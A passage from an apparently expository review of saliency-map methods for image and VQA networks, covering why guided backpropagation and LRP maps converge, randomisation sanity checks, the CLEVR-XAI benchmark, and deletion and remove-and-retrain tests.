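| First | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −67.5° | 0° |
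| Second | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 112.5° | 45° |

The ordinary gradients of the two answers point in opposite directions, as they should, and both are at right angles to the patch. The guided maps are each only 22.5° from the patch. With more filters, they would move even closer to it and become nearly identical.

The number of filters needed for guided backpropagation to recover an image depends on their size. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. Guided backpropagation recovers images easily from convolutional networks because their filters are small. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, and 4,096 random units produced only noise. Even 70,000 units on a smaller image produced a less clear picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

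Training changes the guided map somewhat. Filters that have learned to detect edges do not respond to smooth patches, so those patches disappear, and higher layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. When they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and left the layers above random, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Scrambling only the first convolutional layer made it blurry. The map therefore contains information about what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, but very little about how the network uses those features to reach an answer.

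They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that VGG-16 answered "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed nearly the same. Across 10,000 images, switching from one answer to another changed the plain gradient map much more than the guided map.

### Backward rules that converge

Sixt and colleagues found a different reason why maps can become independent of the later layers. It applies most clearly to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start with the score of an answer and divide it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. A popular version uses the z⁺ rule, which considers only positive contributions:

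Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. The rule divides each later unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions to its activation.

For a given image, the fractions in one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. The heatmap is a product of such matrices,

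map = Z₁Z₂ … Z_L r

where r contains the relevance at the output and so identifies the answer. Now multiply the first two matrices. Every column of Z₁Z₂ is a mixture of the columns of Z₁ with weights that are never negative, so it lies somewhere between them. The next multiplication mixes these mixtures again. If the columns are arrows, they start out spread over a cone, and the cone gets narrower with every layer. In the limit all columns point in one direction, c, and the product has the form cγᵀ, where γ is a list of multipliers. The map becomes

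map = cγᵀr = (γ · r) c

and the answer affects only the single number γ · r. This number makes the whole map brighter or darker, or reverses its sign. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so a change in brightness is invisible.

Convergence can be fast. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The table compares the maps for two answers, one starting with all the relevance on the first unit and the other with all of it on the second.

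| Layers | Map for first answer | Map for second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.450, 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.563, 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 |

Each layer halves the difference. Ordinary backpropagation avoids this because its matrices have negative entries. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rotates every vector by 45°, so perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular through any number of layers.

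The theorem concerns an infinite product of matrices. It requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, units that are far apart share no inputs, so convergence is partly local and is slower across the whole image. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative gradients to zero is not a matrix multiplication.

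Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence directly. They started the backward pass at a late layer with two random vectors in place of the real signal, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results at earlier layers, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, guided backpropagation and nearly all the other modified rules reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, did not converge until Sixt and colleagues removed that influence. This is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the problem. Methods that use the true gradient, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, do not have this problem, and neither does Grad-CAM.

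Sixt and colleagues also kept the network fixed and changed only the class that the map was supposed to explain. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suggest that few people noticed this similarity because the usual test photographs show one kind of object, so nobody had reason to make a map for a second class.

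In VQA, people ask different questions about the same photograph, so it matters whether a map changes with the question. The 2015 VQA network combines the question with the image after all the convolutional layers. If signals from above those layers hardly affect the shape of a guided backpropagation map, two questions about one photograph will produce nearly the same map. None of these studies tested a VQA network, but the 2015 network used a VGGNet to encode images, and Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues both observed the effect in VGGNets. This fits the suspicion that guided backpropagation agreed with people in 2016 because it outlines conspicuous objects.

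### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images confound the weight test. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since most of its photographs show one centred object.

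Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use different pixels from an untrained one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In a second, they combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the correct label. They fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted both photographs for an untrained network and the espresso for the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

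The objection to the original test images is sound, and it means that a similarity score from MNIST alone should count for little. But the new tasks don't refute the criticism of guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but report no similarity scores. More importantly, they compare networks that were trained differently, so the convolutional layers can differ as well as the layers above them. Nie and colleagues predict that guided maps will change in that case, because convolutional layers that have learned to filter out baboons will leave only the espresso for guided backpropagation to recover. The tasks don't include the harder comparison between maps for two answers of the same network. Sixt and colleagues found almost no difference between such maps.

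The result of the weight test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three object detectors. They scored the changes by eye on 15 detections, with points for features such as a change of texture. On EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both got the top score of 7. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation got 1 and Integrated Gradients got 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's special rule never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. The sample is small and the ratings are subjective, but this explanation doesn't depend on them. A result for guided backpropagation on a ReLU network therefore cannot be carried over to a network with other activation functions.

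### Does the test reward noise?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the design of the cascading test. Their starting point is a contradiction. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered more than those found by the plain gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients. These are the methods that do badly when someone scrambles the weights. (Guided backpropagation also scores well on CLEVR-XAI, a VQA benchmark with known answers.)

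Part of the contradiction comes from how SSIM works. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so is nearly the whole product. A program that drew new random dots every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues showed, so the plain gradient may score well partly because it is noisy.

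Scrambling the top of a network also leaves much of it unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, later layers cannot either, and every faithful map should leave the patch dark. Shortcut connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. A faithful map of such a network should therefore stay much the same.

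Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of inputs, with those in one group five times as strong as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total will exceed it only about 6% of the time. So regions that excite the early layers will probably dominate the scrambled network's output too.

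Binder and colleagues conclude that the cascading test can show whether a method reacts to the learned weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that do. This seems right, and it leaves no basis for treating a low SSIM as a sign of quality. It is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps also stay the same when computed for a different answer. What survives scrambling the weights cannot explain that result, because the comparison leaves the weights intact. A method can also find patches that matter without producing maps that are specific to an answer. If a photograph contains one main object, blurring the object's most conspicuous parts will lower the score of the right answer even if an edge detector chose them.

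### A revision from 2025

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to explain guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods with one theory. All four methods remove terms from the backward pass in a way that brings the result closer to the activations of the layer below. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map approaches the image in a random network with one hidden layer, which Nie and colleagues had proved for guided backpropagation alone. They also prove, for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, that a signal already aligned with one layer's activations produces better alignment with the input. The effect accumulates over many layers.

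In this account, random weights don't weaken alignment because they point in all directions equally, so weights that favour some directions should weaken it. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16. Alignment was about as good with weights drawn evenly from a ring as with normally distributed ones, but much worse with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour the diagonals.

Zheng and colleagues then deleted weights from the later layers instead of randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons of a fully connected layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which predicts that no change to the later layers should affect the maps. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because convergence in convolutional layers is partly local. When almost no relevance gets through, whole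 regions of the map may go dark without contradicting the theory. But the experiment shows that these maps do not depend on the image alone, and that a method can fail a test that randomises a layer but respond when most of that layer is deleted.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the role of strong activations by running the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and then from only the weakest 10% above zero. When the pass started from high layers, the two maps were nearly identical, so strong activations can't fully explain why these methods survive scrambling. They propose reading such maps as pictures of the information that reaches the network's decision, with no claim about how important each pixel is. This more modest reading fits the experiments better than the usual one.

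### Shifting every pixel by a constant

A map can also fail by changing when the network's behaviour has not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that behave identically on corresponding images. They added a constant m to the input x and corrected for it in the first layer. If a unit in that layer computes w · x + b, the new network has the bias b − w · m, and

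w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every later activation is the same, and so are all the outputs and gradients. The two networks differ only in how they encode brightness.

Kindermans and colleagues used a three-layer fully connected network that recognises MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. In the original encoding, black is 0 and white is 1; a shift of −1 changes these values to −1 and 0. Gradient×Input gives pixels with value 0 a score of 0, so it can highlight only the digit in the original encoding and only the background in the shifted one. For example, if the gradient is 2 in both encodings, the shift lowers a white pixel's score from 2 to 0 and a black pixel's score from 0 to −2.

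| Method | All pixels shifted equally | Pixels shifted in a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient×Input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, reference zero | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Same map | Different map |

SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, but the shift cannot change Grad-CAM's maps, because they depend only on activations and gradients from a later layer, which the shift does not affect.

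With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives the same map after an equal shift to every pixel, because "black" means the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the image. A patterned shift moves different pixels by different amounts, so a uniformly dark image no longer corresponds to the old black one. Shifting the reference by the same pattern would leave the difference between image and reference unchanged, and so the map would not change either. The failure is therefore in the choice of reference, not the formula. A zero reference is a black picture in one encoding and a white picture in the other, and each map correctly divides up a different change in the output. This is still a practical danger, because shifting the input is a common step in preparing images and someone reading the finished heatmap may not know which picture zero stood for.

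Guided backpropagation passes this test because its maps depend on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. The plain gradient also passes, but it fails a similar test by Srinivas and Fleuret, who added the same function to every answer's score.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image. They searched for changes too small to see that would alter the heatmap as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with a network of their own. They compared the heatmaps before and after by rank correlation and by the overlap between their most important pixels. For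 all three methods, they found images that looked the same and had the same predicted class but very different heatmaps.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the creases between the linear pieces of a deep network, where the gradient jumps. A network with two inputs and the output

S = max(2x₁, 2x₂)

has such a crease where x₁ = x₂, and a single ReLU is enough to build it.

| Input | Output | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients, reference zero |
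|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 2.00 | (2, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 2.00 | (0, 2) | (0, 2.00) |

The inputs differ by 0.01 and the outputs are equal, but all the importance moves from one input to the other. Integrated Gradients doesn't help, because the whole path from zero lies on one side of the crease. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.2 does help, because it gives each input a score of about 1 in both cases.

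Such a change may not be an error in the map. Both gradients in the table are correct, and strictly speaking the network does respond to a different input on each side of the crease. Ghorbani and colleagues also kept only the predicted class constant. The probabilities could change, and a network can reach the same class from different evidence. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful than the constant shift, where the two networks agree on every output. It is, however, strong evidence against the common practice of treating one heatmap as a description of how the network handles images of that kind.

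Making the network smoother reduces the problem. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs and max-pooling with smooth substitutes, maps from Integrated Gradients predicted the effect of small changes to the input much better.

People can also manipulate heatmaps deliberately, so a map from someone with an interest in the result is poor evidence of how a network works. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different place, the doctor cannot tell where to sample, even if both maps are mathematically correct.

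## Tests where the right answer is known

A heatmap can change when the network's weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. To test for this, researchers build images in which they control which pixels determine the correct answer, train a network on them, and check whether its heatmaps highlight those pixels.

### CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a test of this kind for VQA. It extends CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects on a grey surface, where each question has one of 28 possible answers. They generated 10,000 new scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. The program that draws a scene has the position of every object, so it can also produce an exact mask of each object's pixels.

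The 39,761 simple questions ask about the colour, shape, size or material of a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct region is that object. The 100,000 complex questions also cover comparisons, counting and spatial relations, so several objects can matter. Arras and colleagues made several masks for these questions. The strictest mask contains only the objects that have to be singled out to answer the question.

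They compared heatmaps for a Relation Network, which they trained on the original CLEVR data. Four convolutional layers turn a 128 × 128 image into a 7 × 7 grid. The network then forms pairs of grid cells, adds an LSTM's summary of the question to each pair and passes the result through four fully connected layers. It sums the outputs for all pairs, and a three-layer classifier chooses the answer. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the heatmap comparison included only correct answers.

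Two measures compare a heatmap with a mask of K pixels:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

rank accuracy = number of the K highest-scoring pixels inside the mask / K

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the target object covers three. The map gives the target's pixels scores of 6, 1 and 1, gives two other pixels 2 each, and leaves the rest at 0. The target's pixels hold 8 of the total score of 12, so the mass accuracy is 8/12 = 0.67. The three highest-scoring pixels are the 6 and the two 2s, and only the 6 is on the target, so the rank accuracy is 1/3.

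The target of a simple question covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average. A uniformly bright map would therefore have a mean mass accuracy of about 0.03, and a random map would have about the same rank accuracy.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the answer's score among the units of each earlier layer, did best on this benchmark. The result depends on the rule for dividing the score. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, so its activation is 2, and it has a relevance of 2 to divide among its inputs.

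| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule: in proportion to all contributions | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| z⁺ rule: in proportion to positive contributions | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ε-rule is named after a small number added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Wang and colleagues note that the rule is equivalent to Gradient×Input apart from that number and a scaling factor. It performed very poorly on CLEVR-XAI when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer. The best version of LRP used the z⁺ rule in all hidden layers, with positive bias terms included in the denominator, and a special rule for the pixels.

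### Results on CLEVR-XAI

The table shows mean results for the simple questions. "Large targets" are objects that cover more than 1,000 pixels, and the last column counts relevance on any object in the scene.

| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on target, large targets | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
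| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

For most of the methods, the heatmaps clearly depended on the question. The target takes up about 16% of the total object area, so if guided backpropagation simply outlined every object, about 16% of its relevance on objects would fall on the target. The actual figure is about 80% (0.58 out of 0.72).

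Grad-CAM did worst, with a mass accuracy of 0.09. Arras and colleagues attribute this to its averaging of the gradient over the grid, which dilutes the information about position. The grid is also very coarse. Each of its 49 cells corresponds to about 330 pixels, while a small target covers 189 on average. Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because a map confined to the one correct cell could still put more than half of its relevance on a target of that size. But target size clearly matters, since Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for large targets.

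Wrong answers illustrate what a heatmap can and can't reveal. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". Every method gave the ball a mass accuracy of 0.0, and Arras and colleagues conclude from the maps that the network had looked at a small brown cylinder instead. In another scene the network called a red ball brown, and LRP put 88% of its relevance on the ball. This map shows that the network found the right object, but not why it got the colour wrong.

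The masks are based on the assumption that the network uses only the target object. For questions about shape, however, the network could also use the object's shadow, which the masks leave out. As a check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The results were almost the same, with 0.87 for LRP and 0.09 for Grad-CAM.

### Settings that change the score

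Arras and colleagues tried different versions of each method and reported the one that scored best on the benchmark's simple questions. They did not use a separate set of questions for the final comparison. The table therefore shows how well each method can do when it is tuned using known right answers, which are never available in practice. Samek, a coauthor, helped invent LRP, though all the methods benefited from tuning.

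The score for Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the reference image. It reached 0.71 when the reference was the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with a black image, the usual choice. The scenes have a grey background, which a grey reference leaves dark in the map whatever the network does, just as a black reference hides black pixels. Much of the 0.97 for relevance on all objects may come from this effect, but it can't explain why the map favours one object over the others.

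SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and noise of 5% of the pixel range. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, which is closer to what Smilkov and colleagues recommend, its mass accuracy was at least 0.10 lower, and it was not much better than the plain gradient.

Arras and colleagues also tried ten ways of pooling the three colour scores of each pixel. Summing their squares generally gave the highest mass accuracy, because it favours maps with a few very strong pixels. In the ten-pixel example, squaring every score raises the mass accuracy from 8/12 = 0.67 to 38/46 = 0.83 without changing the order of the pixels. LRP's 0.85 is therefore a share of squared relevance. The best version of the plain gradient squared the gradient before pooling and again during it, so its 0.49 is a share of fourth powers.

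Arras and colleagues tuned the settings on the simple questions and kept them for the complex ones, which partly tests the tuning. With the strictest masks, LRP scored 0.82 on the complex questions, Integrated Gradients 0.67, guided backpropagation 0.65, the plain gradient 0.45 and Grad-CAM 0.15. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the simple ones, but the scenes and the network were the same, so these results do not show that the settings would suit photographs.

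### Why CLEVR-XAI and the randomisation tests disagree

Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation tests but does well on CLEVR-XAI, while Grad-CAM does the opposite. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation tests are too far from the actual prediction task, since they compare the network with a randomised one that nobody would use in practice.

A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different things. Randomisation tests measure whether a map depends on what the network has learned, while CLEVR-XAI measures whether the map of a working network lands on the right object. A program that read the question and coloured in the correct object would score 1.0 on CLEVR-XAI without running the network, but it would fail every randomisation test. Conversely, a map that was always shifted 50 pixels to the left would change with the weights but miss most targets.

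The structure of the Relation Network may also help guided backpropagation and LRP. Sixt and colleagues found that maps from such methods hardly change when they explain a different answer, but CLEVR-XAI varies the question and tests maps only for the answer the network gave. A Relation Network combines the question with every pair of grid cells before the fully connected layers, so the question influences which units are active for each part of the image. Because guided backpropagation and LRP both use these activations, their maps can follow the question even if they would look the same for another answer. Consistent with this, guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when its special rule applied to all ReLUs in the network than when it applied only to those in the convolutional layers.

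In the 2015 VQA network, the question does not affect the image encoder's activations, so the good result for guided backpropagation on CLEVR-XAI only weakly supports the maps that Goyal and colleagues made in 2016. Depth may also matter. Arras and colleagues, whose network has 12 layers, suggest that the problem Sixt and colleagues describe becomes serious only in much deeper networks.

### Gradients on blocks without information

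Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted information in much simpler images. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image, so it gives no information about the label.

The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they did not need it. Yet the plain gradients of a small fully connected network and an 18-layer ResNet highlighted both blocks.

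Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by training networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit but not the pattern.

A linear function shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes S = x₁ + x₂, and the informative signal is in either x₁ or x₂, while the other is 0. For the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), although the whole score comes from x₁. The gradient is correct, since a signal in x₂ would have counted just as much, but it is the wrong quantity for explaining this score. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer: there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally strong in every block where the signal could appear and zero in blocks where it never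 does.

This is a serious problem for visual question answering (VQA), in which the relevant object can be almost anywhere. However, for networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input, the gradient highlighted only the digit. The experiments tested the plain gradient, so their results may not apply to methods that measure contribution.

### Planted shortcuts

People often use heatmaps to look for spurious cues, which are features that correlate with a label in the training data but are otherwise unrelated to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added each cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A network counted as relying on a cue if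 adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. A network counted as normal if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

They then used the structural similarity index to compare heatmaps with an ideal map that showed only the cue. These are the results for estimating a child's age from hand X-rays with a hospital tag.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
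|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation best shows a tag that the network uses, but it also produces the most convincing false alarms. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on the tag. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background.

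A person who doesn't suspect a cue may never look at an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on ordinary images. For the hand X-rays with the tag as the cue, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that none of the methods would reliably warn the user. This seems right for guided backpropagation, but the lower figures are harder to interpret because noisy maps from two separately trained networks would differ even without a cue. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad maps did not reliably reject the faulty network, even when they knew which kinds of cue to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022), by contrast, concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

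Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar experiment with a watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and absent from a third. Only networks trained on the first set could使用 it as a shortcut, and their results show that they used it. Their AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the label.

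Clark and colleagues tested five heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. If the heatmaps revealed shortcuts, the watermark should have been much brighter for networks trained on data where it was informative than for the others. But this difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark area's relative importance, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45%. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter.

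LRP is known partly for an earlier study in which it showed that a network was relying on a photographer's watermark to recognize horses. Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark was bright in the maps when the network used it, but it was just as visible when the network had no reason to use it. Some of that brightness may be justified, because networks trained without the watermark did slightly worse on pictures that had it, so it did affect them. The comparison also used absolute values, which hide differences in sign. Neither point helps someone who wants to know whether a network has learned a shortcut.

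### Deletion tests

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on. The most common substitute for a known answer is a deletion test, which removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how much the network's score or accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that those pixels were important.

But the network may also fail because the edited image is unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

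Another test used an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. The worst possible ranking puts those four last. Yet without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when the inputs this ranking listed as most important were removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

### Remove and retrain

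In the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, Hooker and colleagues computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They did this five times for each setting. A better heatmap should make the new networks less accurate. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed.

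| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

The three standard methods did worse than random choice, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than anything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

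These results contradict CLEVR-XAI, where Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were among the best methods. Grad-CAM's ranking also reverses. In a remove-and-retrain experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM among the most successful methods. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation determined which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone.

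Remove-and-retrain measures how much information about the label is left in the images after the highlighted pixels are removed, which is not the same as what the original network used. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first pixel. When that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the map appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundancy and remove different fractions of the pixels to detect it, but this doesn't change what the test measures.

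The shape of the removed area also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when the removed pixels were randomly scattered, but 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, but scattered pixels are much easier to infer from their neighbours than a large missing region that may contain the bird.

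A method can therefore score well just by producing smooth maps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring existing heatmaps, which can't add information about the network but improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* likewise found that smoothing its own method's maps brought them up to the level of Grad-CAM. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, and removing such solid areas may partly explain their excellent scores.

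In a different retraining test, Shah and colleagues trained one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever the networks saw less than 40% of the image. For networks trained to resist small changes to the image, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy. These results agree with those from BlockMNIST, although the two sets of pixels may also differ in how scattered they are.

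### Testing the tests

Recent benchmarks use known answers to check the deletion tests. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed small geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes of shape had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then made heatmaps with ten methods, measured how well each map matched the shape, and checked which of the usual quality scores agreed with that measurement.

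Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the heatmap, so that the image disappears where the map is dark, and measures how much the network's confidence falls, with a smaller fall counting as better. A map that is bright everywhere leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. On ImageNet, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real heatmaps.

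ROAD, a newer deletion test, was more reliable. It removes the most important pixels from one copy of an image and the least important from another, fills the gaps with a noisy blend of their surroundings, and compares the network's confidence in the two copies. Domeniconi and colleagues got the best agreement on their own dataset by combining ROAD with two other scores, one of which penalises maps that highlight too much. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, the combination was no better than ROAD alone. ROAD also doesn't solve the problem of smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

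All of these benchmarks except the artificial rankings test explanations of trained networks, and nobody can be certain that a trained network uses the features its designers intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers are trustworthy only if researchers also build the network by hand, because networks can fit the same data equally well in different ways. It therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted networks, but this setting isn't meant to resemble real use.

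FunnyBirds keeps the trained network and measures how much it relies on each part of a bird. Researchers remove one part, such as the beak or a wing, and see how much the output changes. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), the known answer this produces closely matches the network's actual decision process. It gives the importance of whole parts, not of each pixel.

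## Training VQA models to look where people look

From 2019, several teams used heatmaps to correct VQA models rather than explain them. They trained each model until its gradients were largest in the regions that people had found important. If gradients show what a model uses, this training should make it rely on those regions. Later experiments with deliberately wrong regions showed that a model can improve just as much without relying on the regions people chose.

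### Changing the answer frequencies

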